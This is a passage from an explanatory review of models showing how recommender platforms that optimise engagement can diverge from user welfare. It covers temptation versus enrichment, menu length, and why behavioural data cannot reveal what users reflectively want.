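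A feed with p = 0.75, q = 0.5 and v = 3 also has an average session of five items and a utility of 1. Its users want only two of the five items, and impulse keeps them there for the other three. The loss of utility is the same for both feeds, so a loss does not prove that temptation caused it. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. If one item in ten were a break reminder of the kind described above, utility would rise from 1 to 1.7 on this moreish feed but fall from 1 to 0.4 on the padded one.

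Engagement and user welfare can also diverge when users always pick the best available option. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that repeatedly recommends two items, and the user picks one or neither. Engagement is how often the user picks something. In the paper's main calculation, popular items are worth 1 on average to every user. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few enthusiasts and −1 to everyone else, so their average worth across the population is zero, the same as picking neither. Each item's worth also varies at random.

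If enthusiasts are rare enough, the platform maximizes engagement by recommending only popular items. The model's formulas imply that users then pick something 84% of the time. If the platform replaces one of the two popular items with a niche one, ordinary users pick something only 76% of the time. Enthusiasts do so almost 100% of the time, but there are too few of them to offset the drop. Engagement also counts each choice once, however much the user enjoys the item, so it reflects little of what enthusiasts gain.

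Besbes and colleagues compare this policy with one that starts by recommending one item of each kind and returns to popular items only when the user's choices suggest that they are not an enthusiast. Enthusiasts almost never pass over a niche item, so the platform can usually stop recommending niche items after the first refusal. It therefore loses engagement only briefly, while enthusiasts continue to benefit.

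How the two policies compare depends on the discount factor, the weight the platform gives each round relative to the one before. With a discount factor of 0.99, the exploratory policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. A platform that cared only about the current round would have to give up 10.6% of its engagement to raise utility by 29.3%.

The gain in average utility goes entirely to the enthusiasts. If they made up 1% of users, a niche item would be worth 99 to each of them, while the other 99% would lose a little during the trial. The percentages above describe the limit as enthusiasts become ever rarer and their enthusiasm grows without bound, so they do not estimate what a real platform could achieve. Besbes and colleagues also simulated less extreme distributions of tastes, with a platform that does not know the distribution. Engagement and utility still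 conflicted when few users liked niche content.

Content or design can also raise engagement at users' expense by making further time on the platform more attractive. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, show that a platform funded by advertising can profit from harmful content when that content complements time spent there. Under a subscription model, harmful content reduces what people will pay, so the incentive disappears unless users also value the platform for the other people on it. Ichihashi and Kim describe a case without addiction, in which a service demands personal data at registration and uses it to personalize the service. Demanding more data can make the service worth less to the user overall, because of the lost privacy, and still increase the time they spend on it, because that privacy is already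 lost when they decide how long to stay.

Perfectly rational users can even end up gaining nothing. In Hébert and Zhong's *Engagement Maximization* (2022), a user wants information in order to make a decision, and the platform controls what information arrives and when. In one example, two possibilities are equally likely, and the user gains 1 for a correct decision, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 2 per unit of time spent waiting. The best information for the user is 73% reliable and makes using the platform worth 0.24. Information that is 92% reliable but takes more than three times as long to arrive makes using the platform worth only 0.02, but the user still waits for it. The platform can make the information rarer and more precise until the user gains nothing by waiting.

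Hébert and Zhong prove that this holds much more generally if the platform can send any kind of signal. If the platform can only change the user's beliefs gradually, its interests and the user's can coincide completely.

Rational users may also regret a session. *Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022) describes a platform that shows advertisements to someone waiting for useful information. After each advertisement, the platform either provides the information or shows another advertisement. The viewer cannot recover the time already spent, so after each advertisement they consider only whether it is worth waiting longer. The platform can set the odds so that continuing is always just worthwhile, and an unlucky viewer may sit through so many advertisements that they would have been better off never starting.

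## What happens when users choose among recommended items?

On a feed that plays one item after another, the user decides only whether to continue. The home page of Netflix or YouTube shows many items at once, and the user has to pick one. Impulse can then lead the user to pick a worse item, even if the visit gets no longer. Anwar and colleagues model this choice. They think their model fits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where posts take so little time to consume that users consume almost every post they are shown.

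### Enrichment, temptation and the choice rule

In the model, every item has an enrichment e and a temptation m, which can differ from user to user. The user gives each available option a score,

choice score = c × e + (1 − c) × m,

and takes the option with the highest score. The choice weight c lies between 0 and 1. At c = 1, only enrichment counts and people's choices reveal what is good for them. At c = 0.25, temptation counts three times as much as enrichment.

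The user chooses among the recommended items and one outside option, such as studying or opening another app. The outside option has its own enrichment and temptation and varies at random from round to round, and the platform does not know in advance which one the user has.

The two selves do not take turns here, as they do in the session model. Both influence every choice, in fixed proportions. Three items with invented numbers show what this does to a user with c = 0.25:

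| Item | Enrichment (e) | Temptation (m) | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lawrence of Arabia* | 10 | −4 | −0.5 |
| An episode of *MythBusters* | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |

The user picks the cat videos, which are worth the least, and the most enriching item comes last.

To see when this happens in general, take an item A that is less enriching than an item B. The user prefers A when c × e_A + (1 − c) × m_A is greater than c × e_B + (1 − c) × m_B. Rearranging gives

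(m_A − m_B) / (e_B − e_A) > c / (1 − c).

The left-hand side is A's advantage in temptation divided by its deficit in enrichment. The right-hand side is 1/3 for a user with c = 0.25, 1 for c = 0.5 and 3 for c = 0.75. The cat videos have 4 more units of temptation than *MythBusters* and 5 fewer of enrichment, a ratio of 0.8. Users with c below about 0.44 therefore pick the cat videos, and those with a higher c pick *MythBusters*.

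The same threshold determines when the whole ranking reverses. Suppose that temptation falls by k for each additional unit of enrichment, so that m = m₀ − k × e. The choice score is then

(1 − c) × m₀ + [c − (1 − c) × k] × e.

If k is greater than c/(1 − c), the term in square brackets is negative, and every increase in enrichment lowers the score. A platform that ranks items by how readily users choose them then puts the least enriching item first and the most enriching one last, which is inversion. At c = 0.25, this happens once k exceeds 1/3. Below the threshold, ranking items by users' choices still gives the correct order, even though the better items are less tempting. A negative relation between temptation and enrichment therefore makes clicks misleading only if it is steep enough for the given user.

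### Harm from one more recommendation

An extra recommendation can hurt a user if temptation leads them to choose it over a better item. For example, someone choosing between *Lawrence of Arabia* and *MythBusters* gets 6 units of enrichment, but only 1 if the platform adds the cat videos. Without temptation, an extra recommendation could never hurt, because a user who did not want it would pick something else.

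The inversion condition also shows how large the loss can be. An added item can displace a better one only if the loss of enrichment is less than its temptation advantage multiplied by (1 − c)/c, which is 3 at c = 0.25. Because the model puts no upper limit on temptation, the harm is also unlimited. An item with an enrichment of −100 would still displace *MythBusters* if its temptation exceeded about 37. In practice, the harm one recommendation could do depends on how tempting content can get, and a platform with an enormous catalogue has many chances to find extremely tempting items.

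Users are also less protected than in the session model, where the reflective self can refuse a bad visit. In Anwar and colleagues' model, users compare the outside option with the recommended items using the same choice score, so they can choose a tempting recommendation over a better outside option in every round.

In this model, a tempting item that the user turns down does not reduce the user's welfare, whereas in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, resisting a hamburger makes the diner worse off. Including that effect would strengthen the case for shorter lists.

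Because of crowding-out, a platform may also have to choose between learning more about its users and serving them well. Platforms usually discover people's tastes by showing them a varied selection and recording what they pick. Anwar and colleagues point out that a larger selection is more likely to include something very tempting, which users may pick over something better for them.

### Why the most enriching item can be a bad recommendation

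A recommendation can enrich the user only if the user chooses it, and that choice depends on the alternatives. Recommending the item with the highest enrichment may therefore fail to enrich the user, even if the platform knows every item's enrichment. The *Lawrence of Arabia* DVD, for example, sat unwatched for four months.

Suppose that the same user, with c = 0.25, sees only one recommendation. Their outside option is online gambling, exam preparation or the limited entertainment on a long flight. The last three columns show how much enrichment they end up with:

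| Outside option | Its enrichment and temptation | Its choice score | If the platform recommends *Lawrence of Arabia* | If it recommends *MythBusters* | If it recommends cat videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | −4 and 4 | 2 | −4 (gambles) | 6 | 1 |
| Exam preparation | 12 and −2 | 1.5 | 12 (studies) | 6 | 1 |
| In-flight entertainment | 0 and −2 | −1.5 | 10 | 6 | 1 |

On the flight, the film is the best recommendation because the user watches it. It is also the best for the student, but only because the student turns it down and goes back to work. For the gambler, it is the worst of the three, and even the cat videos would be better because they keep the user from gambling. If the platform showed all three items, the user would pick the cat videos in each case.

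Anwar and colleagues give the examples of the gambler and the student, but not the numbers. They suggest that an informational video about large language models would do little to keep someone from gambling, but that *MythBusters* might. For the student, the video about language models could be a good recommendation because it would probably send them back to their books.

Companies think about users' outside options, though not always to improve them. Anwar and colleagues cite Luis von Ahn, creator of the language-learning app Duolingo, who acknowledges a trade-off between how much the app teaches and how well it retains users who have more distracting apps on their phones. They also cite Reed Hastings of Netflix, who counted sleep among the company's competitors. In the model, users may well benefit when a platform draws them away from a more distracting app, but probably not when it draws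 them away from sleep.

### The greedy policy

Anwar and colleagues therefore propose that a platform maximize the enrichment of what users consume rather than of what it recommends. Their objective is the expected total enrichment over a fixed number of rounds, including rounds in which the user takes the outside option, so the platform gains when a student closes the app to study.

A "locally greedy" policy is optimal, according to the paper's theorem. In each round, the platform recommends the item, among those the user has not yet consumed, that would give the user the most enrichment on average when the user chooses between it and the outside option. The policy ignores later rounds.

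Suppose the user in the table would otherwise gamble on half the evenings and study on the other half. Recommending the film gives an average of 4, *MythBusters* gives 6 and the cat videos give 1, so the greedy policy recommends *MythBusters*. If the user would gamble on only one evening in five, the film's average rises to 8.8 and it becomes the better recommendation.

The claim that a platform should ignore the future needs proof, because recommending a good item now may use it up. The proof first reduces any policy to a sequence of single recommendations, each of which the user either takes or passes over. This is possible because the user always takes the option with the highest choice score, so showing a list has the same effect as showing only its highest-scoring item.

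The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of rounds. A policy could start with the item ranked fourth by the greedy measure and be greedy from then on. In some cases, the greedy policy would also have reached that item before the last round, so both policies make the same recommendations in a different order and get the same total. In all other cases, the first policy uses a round on the fourth-ranked item that the greedy policy would have used on a better one. Starting with a lower-ranked item can therefore never raise the expected total.

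This argument requires that items keep their value over time, that the user's outside options follow the same distribution in every round, and that consuming one item does not change the value of another. The last requirement fails for a lecture series if the second lecture makes no sense without the first, because a dull first lecture may be worth recommending to prepare the user for the second. It also fails when a user has had enough after two videos, as in the session model.

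The theorem also assumes that the platform knows the enrichment and temptation of every item and every outside option, the user's choice weight, and the probability of each outside option. The only thing it does not know is which outside option the user has in the current round.

For a platform with less information, Anwar and colleagues describe a way to estimate these quantities from past recommendations, choices and ratings, on the assumption that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do. The platform can tell when a user has gone elsewhere but not what they did instead. It therefore needs further assumptions: that the choice scores of outside options follow a normal distribution, that these scores are independent of the options' enrichment, and that the platform knows the average enrichment of outside options, perhaps from short surveys. If E is that average and P is the probability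 that the user takes an item with enrichment e, then recommending the item gives an expected enrichment of

E + P × (e − E).

The platform should look for an item that is better than the user's usual alternative and that the user is likely to choose over it. If every item is worse than the alternative, the platform should recommend the one with the smallest expected loss, P × (E − e). That may be an item the user is unlikely to choose, or one only slightly worse than the alternative.

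The independence assumption is stricter than it looks, because enrichment is part of the choice score. Enrichment and the score are uncorrelated only if temptation falls by exactly c/(1 − c) on average for each unit of enrichment, which is the threshold for inversion. If temptation falls faster, the outside options that users choose over the platform's recommendation tend to be less enriching than average. The formula then overstates what users gain by leaving, and the platform lets them leave too readily.

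### Simulated users

Anwar and colleagues tested the policy on 1,000 simulated users, 250 items and 100 outside options. They drew each user's choice weight from a distribution that peaks near 0.25. Each run began with 25 rounds in which users saw 15 random items, to give the algorithms some data. In the next 50 rounds, users saw 15 items selected by either the policy or one of four baselines, which ranked items by enrichment alone, temptation alone, predicted ratings or predicted clicks.

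The average platform item had an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 0. In one scenario, outside options were worse but more tempting, averaging −5 for enrichment and about 11.7 for temptation. In another, they were better but less tempting, averaging 15 and −10. For a user with c = 0.25, the average outside option scores 7.5 in the first scenario and −3.75 in the second, while the average platform item scores 2.5. Users therefore tend to leave the platform when staying would be better for them, and stay when leaving would be better.

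The proposed algorithm gave users more enrichment than all four baselines in both scenarios, whether the algorithms knew the true values or had to estimate them. Anwar and colleagues plot the results but do not give numerical margins. When the outside options were worse, ranking by clicks or temptation did better than ranking by ratings or enrichment because it kept users away from those options. When the outside options were better, ranking by clicks or ratings hurt users by keeping them on the platform. Ranking by enrichment alone could also hurt users, since even the platform's best items could be worth less than what they would have done instead.

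These results support the argument that the right recommendation depends on the outside option. They are weaker evidence that the algorithm would work on a real platform, because the simulated users follow the choice rule that the algorithm assumes. The theorem also does not fully explain the results, because it identifies the best single item, and a list of 15 good items can still contain one that crowds out the best. Anwar and colleagues found that the algorithm kept its lead when enrichment and temptation had skewed distributions with more extreme values.

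In the simulations, the proposed algorithm shifted consumption towards items with more enrichment and less temptation. Anwar and colleagues expect creators to respond by making more such items, but the simulations could not show this because the catalogue was fixed.

### The MovieLens test

Anwar and colleagues also used MovieLens, a dataset of 32 million ratings that about 201,000 people gave to 87,500 films. The dataset does not record which films the site recommended or which ones users chose, so the researchers simulated the clicks. They sampled users and films, took 25 ratings from each user, and treated each rating as a round in which the user had chosen that film. They used the output of a ratings-based recommender as the films the user had supposedly turned down. If the rated film was not in their sample, they counted it as an outside option.

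They also assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings, so that a film's rating measured its enrichment. They reasoned that people visit MovieLens mainly to rate films rather than to watch them. They estimated each film's temptation and each user's choice weight from these data, then treated the estimates as the true values and simulated 50 further rounds. The proposed algorithm again did better than ranking by ratings or by clicks.

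This test shows that the method can run on ratings with a realistic spread of tastes, but not that it can measure temptation. Anwar and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as proof that the algorithm works for real users consuming real items. The ratings came from real people, but nobody in the test chose a film from a list of recommendations or reported whether they were better off. The estimates of temptation are particularly doubtful. If a user rated one film but not another on the simulated list, the method treats this as a choice between them and attributes to temptation whatever the ratings cannot explain, even though the user may never have heard of the other film.

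### How many options should a platform show?

Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to menus and ask how many items a platform should offer. Their example is YouTube with autoplay turned off, where the user picks the next video from a set of suggestions. The usual view is that more options help people find something they like, until the number becomes overwhelming. Both effects move engagement and utility in the same direction, so an A/B test that measures engagement should find roughly the right number of items.

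There is some evidence that long menus overwhelm people. In *RecGaze* (2025), an eye-tracking study of film menus, 27.6% of participants said they felt overwhelmed by ten rows of films, and 19.5% by fifteen films in a row. But feeling overwhelmed is different from giving in to temptation, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that temptation makes engagement tests unreliable here. Each additional option is another chance to tempt the impulsive self.

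In their menu model, having to choose interrupts the impulsive self, so the appeal of the last video no longer leads the user to watch the next one. However, the thumbnails and titles of the suggested videos can trigger the impulsive self again. The user looks through the d options in random order. Each appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and the user immediately takes the first one that does. If none does, the reflective self compares the options and either takes the best one or leaves.

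The probability that none of the d options triggers the impulsive self is (1 − p)ᵈ, so the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ᵈ.

If each item independently has a probability p = 0.1 of tempting the user, the chance that at least one does is 10% for one item, about 27% for three and about 65% for ten. A menu can therefore tempt the user most of the time even if each thumbnail on it would rarely do so alone.

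The calculation assumes that each option has an independent chance of triggering the impulsive self. If instead a user were impulsive on one evening in ten, would click on anything then, and was never impulsive the rest of the time, the probability of an impulsive choice would stay at 10% however long the menu. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) proposes a different model, in which the reflective system overrides the impulsive system's choice with a certain frequency. If that frequency were the same for menus of every size, longer menus would not give the impulsive system more control. The formula alone therefore cannot establish how menu length affects impulsive choices, and the effect has to be measured.

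Suppose that the independence assumption holds, that p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and W = 1, and that each item is worth either 1 or 4 to an interested reflective self, with equal probability. Kleinberg and colleagues' formulas then give these results:

| Options shown (d) | Chance that impulse picks the next item | Session length (T) | Reflective utility (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 4.3 |
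| 5 | 41% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 65% | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 14 | 77% | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 79% | 0 (stays away) | 0 (stays away) |

Three options are best for the user, but fourteen maximize engagement. In an A/B test of three options against ten, sessions would be 63% longer with ten, but utility would be about half as high.

The first few options bring most of the benefit. A single item is worth 2.5 on average, while the best of three is worth about 3.6 and the best of ten almost 4. But the reflective self makes the choice less often as the menu grows, and when impulse picks, the item is worth only 2.5 on average. Longer menus also make it harder to leave. Once the reflective self wants to stop, the user consumes an average of 0.4 more items with three options per menu, 1.9 with ten and 3.4 with fourteen.

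Kleinberg and colleagues repeat the comparison for many values of p and q, using the same two item values. The menu size that maximizes engagement tends to be larger than the one that is best for the user. Both sizes shrink as p rises, because each option is more likely to trigger an impulsive choice. They grow as q rises, because a user who wants to watch more items benefits more often from a good selection. If p is high enough, the user stays away regardless of menu size.

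The numbers in such examples apply only to menus, because p has a different meaning here than in the session model. Even a menu with one option differs from a feed, since the user still has to stop and choose. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that every menu draws on the same mix of content, although they acknowledge that clicking on a celebrity news video is likely to bring up more celebrity news.

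Engagement tests do not always favour too many options. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a counterexample in which p is 0.01, W is 1, and the user wants exactly one item (q = 0). Each item is worth either 1.011 or 1.05, with equal probability. A user who starts an item gives up 1 for the time it takes, plus the expected loss from any further items they consume on impulse.

With one option on each menu, the total cost is about 1.010, so even an item of the poorer kind is barely worth taking. With two options, impulse is more likely to keep the user on the platform afterwards, which raises the cost to about 1.020. The reflective self then leaves if both items are poor, which happens a quarter of the time. Average consumption falls from 1.01 items to 0.77, but utility rises from 0.0204 to 0.0220 because the user is more likely to find an item of the better kind. An engagement test would therefore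 select one option, even though two are best for the user.

The gain is tiny, and the example works only because the poorer item is worth almost exactly as much as what users give up to consume it. Still, it shows that a platform cannot assume the best menu for its users is always shorter than the one it would choose by testing for engagement, because a longer menu can also make users more careful about staying.

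## Why can engagement data alone not show which self is acting?

A platform that looks only at averages can mistake moreish content for good content. For example, the earlier feeds with q = 0.75, p = 0 and q = 0.5, p = 2/3 both had an average session of four items, although a visit to the first was worth four times as much. The platform could have told these two feeds apart by checking how many sessions end after one item, which is a quarter on the first feed and a sixth on the second. But some users who differ greatly in utility produce session data that match in every detail, no matter how many sessions the platform records.

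### Two users with identical sessions

In the session model, the number of items that the reflective self wants follows a geometric distribution. It is at least one, and after each wanted item there is another with probability q. The length of the overrun plus one follows the same kind of distribution, with p in place of q. A session consists of the wanted items and the overrun, so

T + 1 = (wanted items) + (overrun + 1).

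The two terms on the right are independent, and their order does not affect the sum. Swapping the values of p and q therefore leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. The formula for that probability is symmetric in p and q:

P(T = t) = (1 − p)(1 − q)(pᵗ⁻¹ + pᵗ⁻²q + … + qᵗ⁻¹).

Two hypothetical users both have v = 5 and W = 1. The contented user has low moreishness and a long span, while the hooked user has those two values swapped, giving high moreishness and a short span.

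| | Contented user (p = 0.2, q = 0.8) | Hooked user (p = 0.8, q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average session length (T) | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Sessions of one item | 16% | 16% |
| Sessions of more than ten items | 11% | 11% |
| Average number of wanted items | 5 | 1.25 |
| Average overrun | 0.25 | 4 |
| Reflective utility (S) | 19.75 | 1 |

The platform sees only the first three rows. The probability of a one-item session is (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 0.16 here. Two-item sessions are p + q times as common as one-item sessions, and here they are equally common, so p + q = 1. Only 0.2 and 0.8 satisfy both conditions. With enough sessions, the platform can estimate these two numbers to any precision, but it cannot tell which of them is the moreishness.

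More data of the same kind cannot help, because any set of sessions is as probable under one explanation as under the other. An analyst who starts out thinking the two are equally likely should still think so after a billion sessions.

A/B tests have the same weakness, even if the platform compares whole distributions of session lengths instead of averages. If p and q both start at 0.5, raising either to 0.8 changes session lengths in exactly the same way. But raising q increases the value of a visit from 7 to 19, while raising p reduces it to 4.

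Value is also hidden, because v does not affect session length, although a sophisticated user's decision to visit sets a lower limit on it. With W = 1, the contented user visits if v is at least 1.05, but the hooked user visits only if v is at least 4.2. If the platform knew from another source that v was 3, it could conclude that anyone with these sessions was the contented user. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that without such knowledge, a platform cannot tell long span from high moreishness by watching behaviour within a session.

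The exact swap depends on the basic model. In the version where interest fades steadily, a user never leaves before the reflective self first wants to, and from then on leaves after each item with probability 1 − p. A platform that knew this version was correct could work out moreishness from its session data. But it cannot always tell from that data which version is correct. Suppose v = 5 and W = 1. A user with p = 0.75 whose interest fades by 80% after each item has the same distribution of session lengths as a user in the basic model with p = 0 and q = 0.75. A visit is worth about 1.9 to the first user and 16 to the second.

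### What clicks leave open

When users choose from a list, their clicks depend on the choice score, c × e + (1 − c) × m. From these clicks, a platform can at best learn each item's score, but not how much of it comes from enrichment and how much from temptation.

For the user with c = 0.25, *MythBusters* had an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 2, which gave a score of 3. An enrichment of 12 and a temptation of 0 would give the same score, and so would an enrichment of −6 and a temptation of 6. In fact, any value of e fits, as long as

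m = (score − c × e)/(1 − c).

The platform does not know c either. The scores in the earlier example were −0.5 for *Lawrence of Arabia*, 3 for *MythBusters* and 4.75 for the cat videos. A second user who feels no temptation (c = 1), and for whom these three numbers are the items' enrichment, would make the same choice as the original user from every possible list. But the cat videos are the best item for the second user and the worst for the original one.

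Revealed preference can therefore explain any set of clicks that Anwar and colleagues' model can produce. Even if a recommender built on the assumption of revealed preference predicted clicks perfectly, its accuracy would not be evidence that the assumption is true.

The same difficulty arises when an algorithm observes whole sequences of decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's goals from their actions, usually by assuming that the person pursues those goals rationally. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) applied such methods to a simulated person with two selves. The reflective self makes the decision but loses utility when it overrules the impulsive self, in proportion to what the impulsive self gives up.

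Peysakhovich's example is a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut is worth 1 to the impulsive self and −1 to the reflective self, while the smoothie is worth 0 and 1. If overruling the impulsive self costs the reflective self k per unit, the smoothie is worth only 1 − k to it. This is less than the donut's −1 whenever k is above 2, so the dieter eats the donut. An assistant that assumes rationality would conclude that the dieter's goal is to eat donuts, and might try to help by supplying more.

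Peysakhovich shows that an algorithm can recover a person's goals if it assumes two selves that discount the future at different rates. The impulsive self has little influence over decisions whose consequences are far away, so those decisions mostly reflect the other self. But the algorithm has to assume this structure before it can estimate the goals from behaviour.

### Any behaviour is compatible with any preferences

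Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores what happens to the person, and a planner, which contains all of the person's biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. They assume that an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could add nothing.

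Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behaviour. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward function.

Someone who scrolls for an hour every evening may value scrolling and act rationally, may hate it and reliably choose whatever they hate most, or may not care and scroll mechanically. All three accounts predict that they will scroll again tomorrow. An assistant that picks the wrong account can do great harm. Whatever it does, under some reward function it will fall short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

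The usual scientific preference for simple explanations does not rule out even the far-fetched one that the scroller always chooses what they hate most. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. By this measure, the three accounts of the scroller are among the simplest, because a program can construct each of them from the behaviour with a few extra instructions. A realistic account of a person's tastes and biases needs more instructions.

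Every realistic account also has a counterpart of about the same length with the opposite preferences. The counterpart reverses the sign of the reward function and adds an instruction for the planner to reverse it back. These claims hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, because a contrived language could give any chosen account a very short description. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

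Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, such as a view about which behaviours are mistakes. Dual-self models of recommender users leave less ambiguity than the theorem does, because they allow only a few planners, while the theorem allows every conceivable one. In the swap example, the session model narrows p and q to two possibilities, but the remaining ambiguity still leaves most of the user's utility unknown.

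Knowing a person's bias exactly may not be enough either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people who discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything t periods away by 1 + kt. These people can make plans that they later abandon, like the person in the first section who keeps planning to exercise tomorrow.

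Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the behaviour of such people does not contain enough information about their rewards to determine the best course of action for them. This holds even if the observer has unlimited data and knows how they discount future rewards.

### How economists measure present bias

Economists face the same problem when they try to estimate present bias from ordinary choices. In the model from the first section, people multiply all later utility by β, so a lower β means stronger present bias and a β of 1 means none. The ordinary discount factor, δ, reduces utility by the same proportion for each further period of delay. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves that, with suitable utilities, any β and δ can fit any pattern of choices. A person with strong present bias and one with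 none can therefore make the same choices if their tastes differ in the right way.

If an economist knows β and δ, the choices determine the utilities uniquely. Abbring and colleagues reach a more optimistic result than Skalse and Abate because they assume that one option has zero utility in all circumstances. The choices cannot show whether this assumption is correct.

Economists estimate β and δ using exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that some observable circumstance changes what a person can expect later but not what they get now. For example, an early meeting makes the effects of late-night scrolling worse the next day, but the videos are presumably just as entertaining tonight. If people scroll less before early meetings, the size of the drop shows how much weight they give to tomorrow.

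Suppose that, because of the meeting, scrolling reduces tomorrow's utility by 2 more units, and the odds that the person scrolls fall by a factor of about 2.7. In Abbring and colleagues' model, the natural logarithm of that factor, which is 1, equals βδ times the change in future utility. If tomorrow is the last period that matters, that change is 2 units, so βδ is 0.5.

This result fits both a strongly present-biased person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 and a merely impatient person with β = 1 and δ = 0.5. Telling them apart requires at least three periods and a second exclusion restriction. In the first period, people discount the third period relative to the second by δ alone, even though they know they will discount it by βδ when the second period arrives.

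In practice, even this may not be enough. Abbring and colleagues find in simulations that they can estimate the product βδ precisely but not β and δ separately, because the two have nearly interchangeable effects on choices. Two restrictions can also leave several pairs of values that fit equally well. Similarly, *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that in the simpler case without present bias, one restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not always to a single one.

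An exclusion restriction can also be false, and we cannot rule this out from choice data alone. If worry about the meeting spoils the videos, or makes them a more welcome distraction, then the meeting also changes tonight's utility and the estimate is wrong.

*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) obtains unique values of β and δ from how choices change as a known final period approaches. The method requires that people's tastes stay the same and that some actions give equal immediate utility. It also requires sophisticated users, because the degree of naivety depends on what people expect to do later, which their choices do not reveal. The method would be hard to apply to a feed, which has no obvious final period.

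### Predicting behaviour and inferring mental states

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) argues that many algorithms solve the wrong problem, because they predict behaviour when their designers want to know about a mental state, such as a preference, that behaviour reflects imperfectly. Inversion is the paper's term for working backwards from behaviour to the mental state.

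Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it, like the host who refills the bowl of chips. The owner limits snacking by keeping only a few small bags of Doritos in the house, but the pantry gradually replaces these with more and larger bags. It correctly predicts that the owner will eat them, and by stocking them it removes the limit the owner had set.

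Inversion, or inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, has been compared to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can convert this time into a distance only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Recording more echoes would not make up for not knowing the speed. Inversion similarly requires a psychological model of how preferences lead to clicks.

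People tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones appear further down. Researchers measured this tendency with eye-tracking studies, and search engines improved their rankings by correcting for it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use this example to argue that a correction can be valuable even if it recovers only part of what a person wants.

They also suggest comparing several kinds of behaviour, because some are more automatic than others. Clicking on an article takes less thought than finishing it or writing a comment. If people click on a type of content much more than one would expect from their deliberate actions, the platform should be wary of those clicks.

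An audit of Facebook found that its main feed gave a lower rank to posts by friends of another race or religion, although users said they valued these posts just as much. The tool that suggests new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show this pattern.

Comparing behaviours still requires assumptions. Someone has to decide which actions are more deliberate, and even the most deliberate action on record may be partly impulsive. To estimate what a fully reflective user would do, the platform has to extrapolate beyond its data, and the answer depends on the psychological model it uses. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that psychologists usually predict the direction of an effect but not its size, and that general methods for inversion did not yet exist when they wrote.

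### Do learning algorithms favour impulsive behaviour?

In the swap example, the data favour neither explanation, so non-identifiability alone does not imply that a recommender will favour the impulsive self. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, makes the stronger claim that learning from behaviour is biased towards impulse. Lerman argues that impulsive responses are easier to predict because they are faster, more frequent and more consistent across people than reflective ones. An algorithm optimised for accurate predictions therefore learns mostly about impulsive responses.

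If, for example, nine out of ten recorded actions are impulsive and the algorithm counts every error equally, impulsive actions have nine times as much influence on what it learns as the other actions do. Lerman adds that the algorithm's recommendations shape the behaviour it learns from next. If it promotes content that provokes quick reactions, the next round of data will contain more of these reactions. Collecting more data or improving the predictions would then make the imbalance worse.

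The argument is plausible, but Lerman offers no theorem to support it. A proof would have to specify how each self behaves and how the algorithm learns, then derive the conditions under which the algorithm gives impulse too much weight. Those conditions need not always hold. Someone who watches a language lesson at seven every evening is acting reflectively and is very easy to predict. Impulsive behaviour may also be erratic, for instance if it depends on a mood that the platform cannot observe. Researchers could investigate whether impulsive behaviour is more predictable on a given platform by comparing how accurately the same algorithm predicts quick and deliberate actions.

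### What could separate the two users

Apart from assumptions such as exclusion restrictions, a platform could look for data on which the contented and hooked users differ:

- Surveys and ratings. If the platform asked how many items they had wanted, the contented user would say five on average and the hooked user just over one.
- Return visits. The hooked user stops visiting once the outside option is worth more than about 1.2, while the contented user keeps visiting until it is worth about 4.8.
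- Advance choices. The hooked user has good reason to set a time limit before opening the app, and the contented user has almost none.
- Interface changes. If turning off autoplay removed all moreishness and changed nothing else, the hooked user's average session would shrink by four items and the contented user's by a quarter of an item.

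## Can surveys and ratings recover what the reflective self values?

The contented user and the hooked user have identical sessions, but they would give different answers if a platform asked about them. Surveys yield much less data than behaviour, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out when engagement is a good guide. The platform can keep using its behavioural data if changes that lengthen sessions also raise reported satisfaction, but it should rely less on engagement if those changes lower satisfaction.

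### Satisfaction and session length

Suppose that a survey after each session gives an estimate, perhaps a noisy one, of what the session was worth to the reflective self. Among sessions of exactly t items, the average utility is

v × (average number of wanted items) − W × t.

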